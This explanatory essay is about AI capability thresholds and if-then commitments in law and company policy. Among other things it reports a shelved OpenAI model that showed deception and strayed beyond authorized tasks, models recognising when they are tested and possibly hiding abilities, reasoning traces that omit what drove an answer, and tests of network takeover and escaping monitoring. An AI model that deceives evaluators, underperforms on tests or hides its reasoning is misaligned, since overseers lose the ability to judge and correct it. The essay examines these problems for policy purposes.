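Howard Lutnick suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 without publishing a standard that the model had failed, so Anthropic could not show that the model met one, and outsiders could not judge whether he had applied one fairly. Since 2023 some AI researchers and companies have argued for naming a dangerous capability, choosing a test for it and agreeing on what to do if a model shows that capability, all before anyone runs the test.

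Supporters call these agreements if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who had funded AI safety work for years and later joined Anthropic, set out the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The idea appeals partly because people who disagree about the danger can sign the same commitment. Someone who thinks AI will never help a novice make a biological weapon loses little by promising to act if a test shows otherwise.

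Governments bind themselves this way in other fields. The US Interior Department adopted rules for sharing the Colorado River in 2007, and the states tightened them in 2019. Under these rules, Arizona and Nevada take less water whenever the department's August forecast puts Lake Mead below 1,075 feet on the following January 1. In August 2021 the forecast put the lake about nine feet below that level. The department declared the river's first official shortage, and Arizona lost about 18% of its yearly share. Nobody had to renegotiate the cuts, because the states had already bargained over the size of each one and anyone could check the lake's level.

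### What the laws attach duties to

No measure of AI is as easy to read as a lake's water level, so legislators have mostly tied duties to things that are easier to count. The table shows what brings a developer under each of the main laws.

| Law | Who or what it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days |
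| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, by the same compute and revenue lines | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Independent audits every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents |

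California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework containing thresholds they write themselves, and it doesn't specify any capability, test or score. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a company doesn't follow its framework. A test result can therefore create a legal duty in California, but only where the company has committed to act on it. The company can also change that commitment, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

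Both states considered stronger rules. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that forbade developers to release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Under that version, a bad test result would have been strong evidence in court, but the governor's negotiated version dropped that rule and followed California's approach. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, also went further than SB 53, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reports that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed its much weaker successor.

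The European law comes closest to a capability trigger. A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and its developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission can also classify a model this way itself, using benchmark results among other evidence. But the act doesn't specify a test or score, so in practice classification depends mostly on the compute figure.

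The US government uses a secret benchmark under Executive Order 14409 to decide which models it wants to see early, but developers choose whether to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or the 30-day review is too short to find the risks.

All these rules put duties on developers, but none requires an official to act when a model crosses a threshold. For example, the Commission may order a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but it doesn't have to. No government has bound itself to act on AI as tightly as the Interior Department has bound itself to act on a reservoir.

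### Compute as a stand-in for ability

Legislators set thresholds in training compute because developers can add it up, and can roughly predict it before training starts. They used 10^26 operations as a guess at which models would be the most capable, not as the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

The guess is already failing. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published internal training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. According to a thread on the LessWrong forum, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the totals include the later stages of training, so Anthropic did not leave out a large part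 of the work, but the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more because the disclosure covers only "most" models.

If training a Claude model took 6 × 10^25 operations, Anthropic would have to notify the European Commission and test the model for systemic risks. California's SB 53 would not require the public report that must accompany a new frontier model, though Anthropic would remain a frontier developer as long as it had trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations. Newsom had objected to an earlier bill, SB 1047, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 still used the 10^26 threshold from that bill.

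Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, now says that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone will miss capable models, and that relying on it left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Anthropic has proposed 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report of his remarks. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, although a company that sells in Europe already faces a threshold of 10^25.

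Lowering the compute threshold would help only temporarily. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 27 months. If algorithms now improve faster, as Kaplan's data suggest, the lower threshold would become outdated sooner.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a better measure. A language model first trains by predicting the next piece of a text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct piece. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. At a probability of 1/2, the loss would be about 0.69.

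Pretraining loss can reveal changes that compute misses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. But loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

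Kaplan fears that a limit on loss alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the data but noted that developers use different text and split it into pieces differently, so a regulator could not easily compare their numbers. Kaplan would rather combine tests of the finished model, checks on whether it can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors. This is a sensible response to the faults of loss and compute, but any limit would again depend on capability tests.

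### Companies that acted on their own thresholds

Companies have more practice with such tests than governments do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a typical test in which novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps toward a biological weapon, some with an AI model and some without. Anthropic ran a related trial on Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Participants planning how to acquire such a weapon scored 63% on average with the model's help and 25% with only the internet. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the company's threshold for stricter safeguards, but it could not rule this out, so it applied them.

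In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI gave up revenue by shelving the model, which suggests that the tests mattered. But this happened during its eleven-day halt to training, while California was investigating it, so it had other reasons to be careful. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

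Anthropic's decision of November 10 is harder to interpret, because the company declared a threshold met based on what it expected to happen. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's policy, which defines a doubling of the pace of progress as two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against the fastest sustained progress Anthropic made without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. The policy applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" all this.

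Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's output, according to a rough calculation in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two count equally, researchers must work about four to nine times as fast, which is the square of the required speedup in methods.

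Anthropic's public position changed quickly:

- In August its public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2.
- On November 2 it told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.
- On November 9 it published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 and did not consider that this model met the threshold, though it called the judgment uncertain.
- On November 10 it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress.

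The evidence behind the August figure was closer to the threshold than readers could know. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes the private version of the report, in which Anthropic thought it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not.

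METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's capability scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. A threshold of 2 falls near the middle of the 1.5 to 2.8 interval, so the scores could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it.

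Other evidence might have settled the question, but the public cannot see it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. The forecasts matter most because Anthropic based its decision on what it expected to happen. The Interior Department also acts on a forecast, but publishes it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, urged Congress to subpoena the full report.

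Acting on expectation made sense because benchmark trends show faster research only after the research is done. The weaker part of Anthropic's commitment is the action attached to it. In its first policy, in 2023, the company promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. Under its current policy, it plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behavior by people and machines, and strengthen its security and alignment research. It lists more demanding steps only as recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. In November it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

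Amodei has since added a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this is far too little. If a runaway process took six more generations of Claude, as he supposes it might, the waits would add up to 12 weeks. Still, the rule is unusually easy to check, at least for someone inside the company, because it sets a specific number, which most of Anthropic's other plans do not.

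### How a result can mislead

If a legislature wrote a capability test into law, the test would have to keep working for years while the models changed. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, shows how hard that is. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, compared with 25% for guessing, and GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Since about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, no model can honestly score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the scores. A rule written in 2020 that applied to models scoring at least 85% would now cover every leading model and could not tell them apart. METR has a similar problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the research skills it tests are becoming harder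 to measure.

Testers can also fail to draw out everything a model can do. In March 2026 researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute published results from "The Last Ones", a simulated network that they later used to test Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 16 with 100 million. The larger budget required more money but no extra skill from the testers. A government that set its threshold at 12 steps and tested with the smaller budget would have passed the model as safe.

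A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models 1,000 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The experiment shows that models can often recognize a test. It doesn't show that they change their behavior as a result, but a model would need this skill to hide an ability only during tests. Reviewing Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers, METR (2026) raised the concern that such awareness could weaken tests of a model's intentions.

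Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it is holding back. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how reliable this reasoning is. They added hints about the answers to exam questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. The hints were artificial, and the questions were easy enough to answer without much writing. Models have to write more when a task is hard, so their reasoning may be more revealing there, but evaluators still can't rely on it to show that a model is holding back.

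Secrecy makes a test's results hard to check. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, an unpublished set of very hard mathematics questions. In January 2025 Epoch AI, which built the set, disclosed that OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April. OpenAI had demonstrated a different version with more computing power, on a slightly different set of problems, so the gap could have arisen without cheating. Outsiders learned about the gap only because Epoch could also run the test. No one outside the government can run the classified hacking benchmark, which is why the Federation of American Scientists has called for independent checks.

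Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access. METR acknowledged that criticizing Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR disclosed all this, which is the best an invited evaluator can do. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, but it could withdraw that access at any time. The European Commission has a firmer right, since it may demand access to a model to test it and fine a developer that refuses.

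Weak testing, hidden reasoning and a model's recognition that it is being tested all tend to make the model look less capable than it is, so a success is stronger evidence than a failure. Three completed attacks showed that Mythos Preview could take over a small network, but ten failures by another model would not show that the other model couldn't. A threshold works better if it applies when testers cannot rule the ability out, as Anthropic's did for Opus 4, although this produces more false alarms.

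### How much evidence is enough

The main dispute behind if-then commitments is how many false alarms to accept. The *International AI Safety Report*, which about 100 experts wrote for some 30 governments in January 2025 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this problem the "evidence dilemma". If officials act early on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, they may be too late, because AI abilities can appear suddenly and rules take years to write. For example, the EU's first duties for general-purpose models took effect more than four years after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The report does not say which mistake is worse, so a government can cite it for either choice. It describes early-warning systems, with measures that new evidence would trigger, as a partial solution.

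Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence before regulating favors companies, because companies largely decide what anyone gets to study. Tobacco firms spent decades calling for more research into harms that their own scientists had already found. The three researchers would therefore begin with 15 rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document risks, report incidents and let outsiders investigate. These rules cost much less than a ban, and adopting them doesn't require assuming that the danger is real.

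One objection is that companies can satisfy such rules with paperwork alone. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with vaguely worded questions. But this also supports Casper's side, because METR could find the fault only after Anthropic had written down its argument and shared it.

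In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Science, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues give evidence a more central role. They want policy to rest on credible evidence that officials can act on, and they want governments to speed up its production through pre-release testing, disclosure, harm monitoring and legal protection for independent researchers. Much of this matches Casper's list. They also insist that officials consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Considering it would have helped in June 2026, when officials suspended Fable 5 over flaws that weaker models could also find.

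Assessments of marginal risk can miss a large total increase when models improve in small steps, because each model may add little to the one before. On a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the British test network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with a series of releases in between. A regulator who compared each model only with its predecessor might never have found a reason to act. Comparing new models with what was available on a fixed date, or with no AI at all, would avoid this.

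In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a careful case against acting on speculative harm. They argue that estimates of the chance of catastrophe have no sound basis, while the harms of restricting AI are more certain, since restrictions concentrate the technology in a few companies and make it harder for everyone else to prepare. They prefer resilience measures, such as better software security, which help whether or not the feared catastrophe happens. In their letter about Mythos, British ministers asked businesses to take measures of this kind.

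Their case was stronger against licensing in 2025 than it is against thresholds now. Since then, agents in a test have broken into another company's systems, so autonomous hacking is no longer speculative, even if a catastrophe from it still is. An if-then commitment also imposes little burden until its condition is met. But the June suspension supports their warning, because officials acted overnight on a speculative harm, without an agreed threshold.
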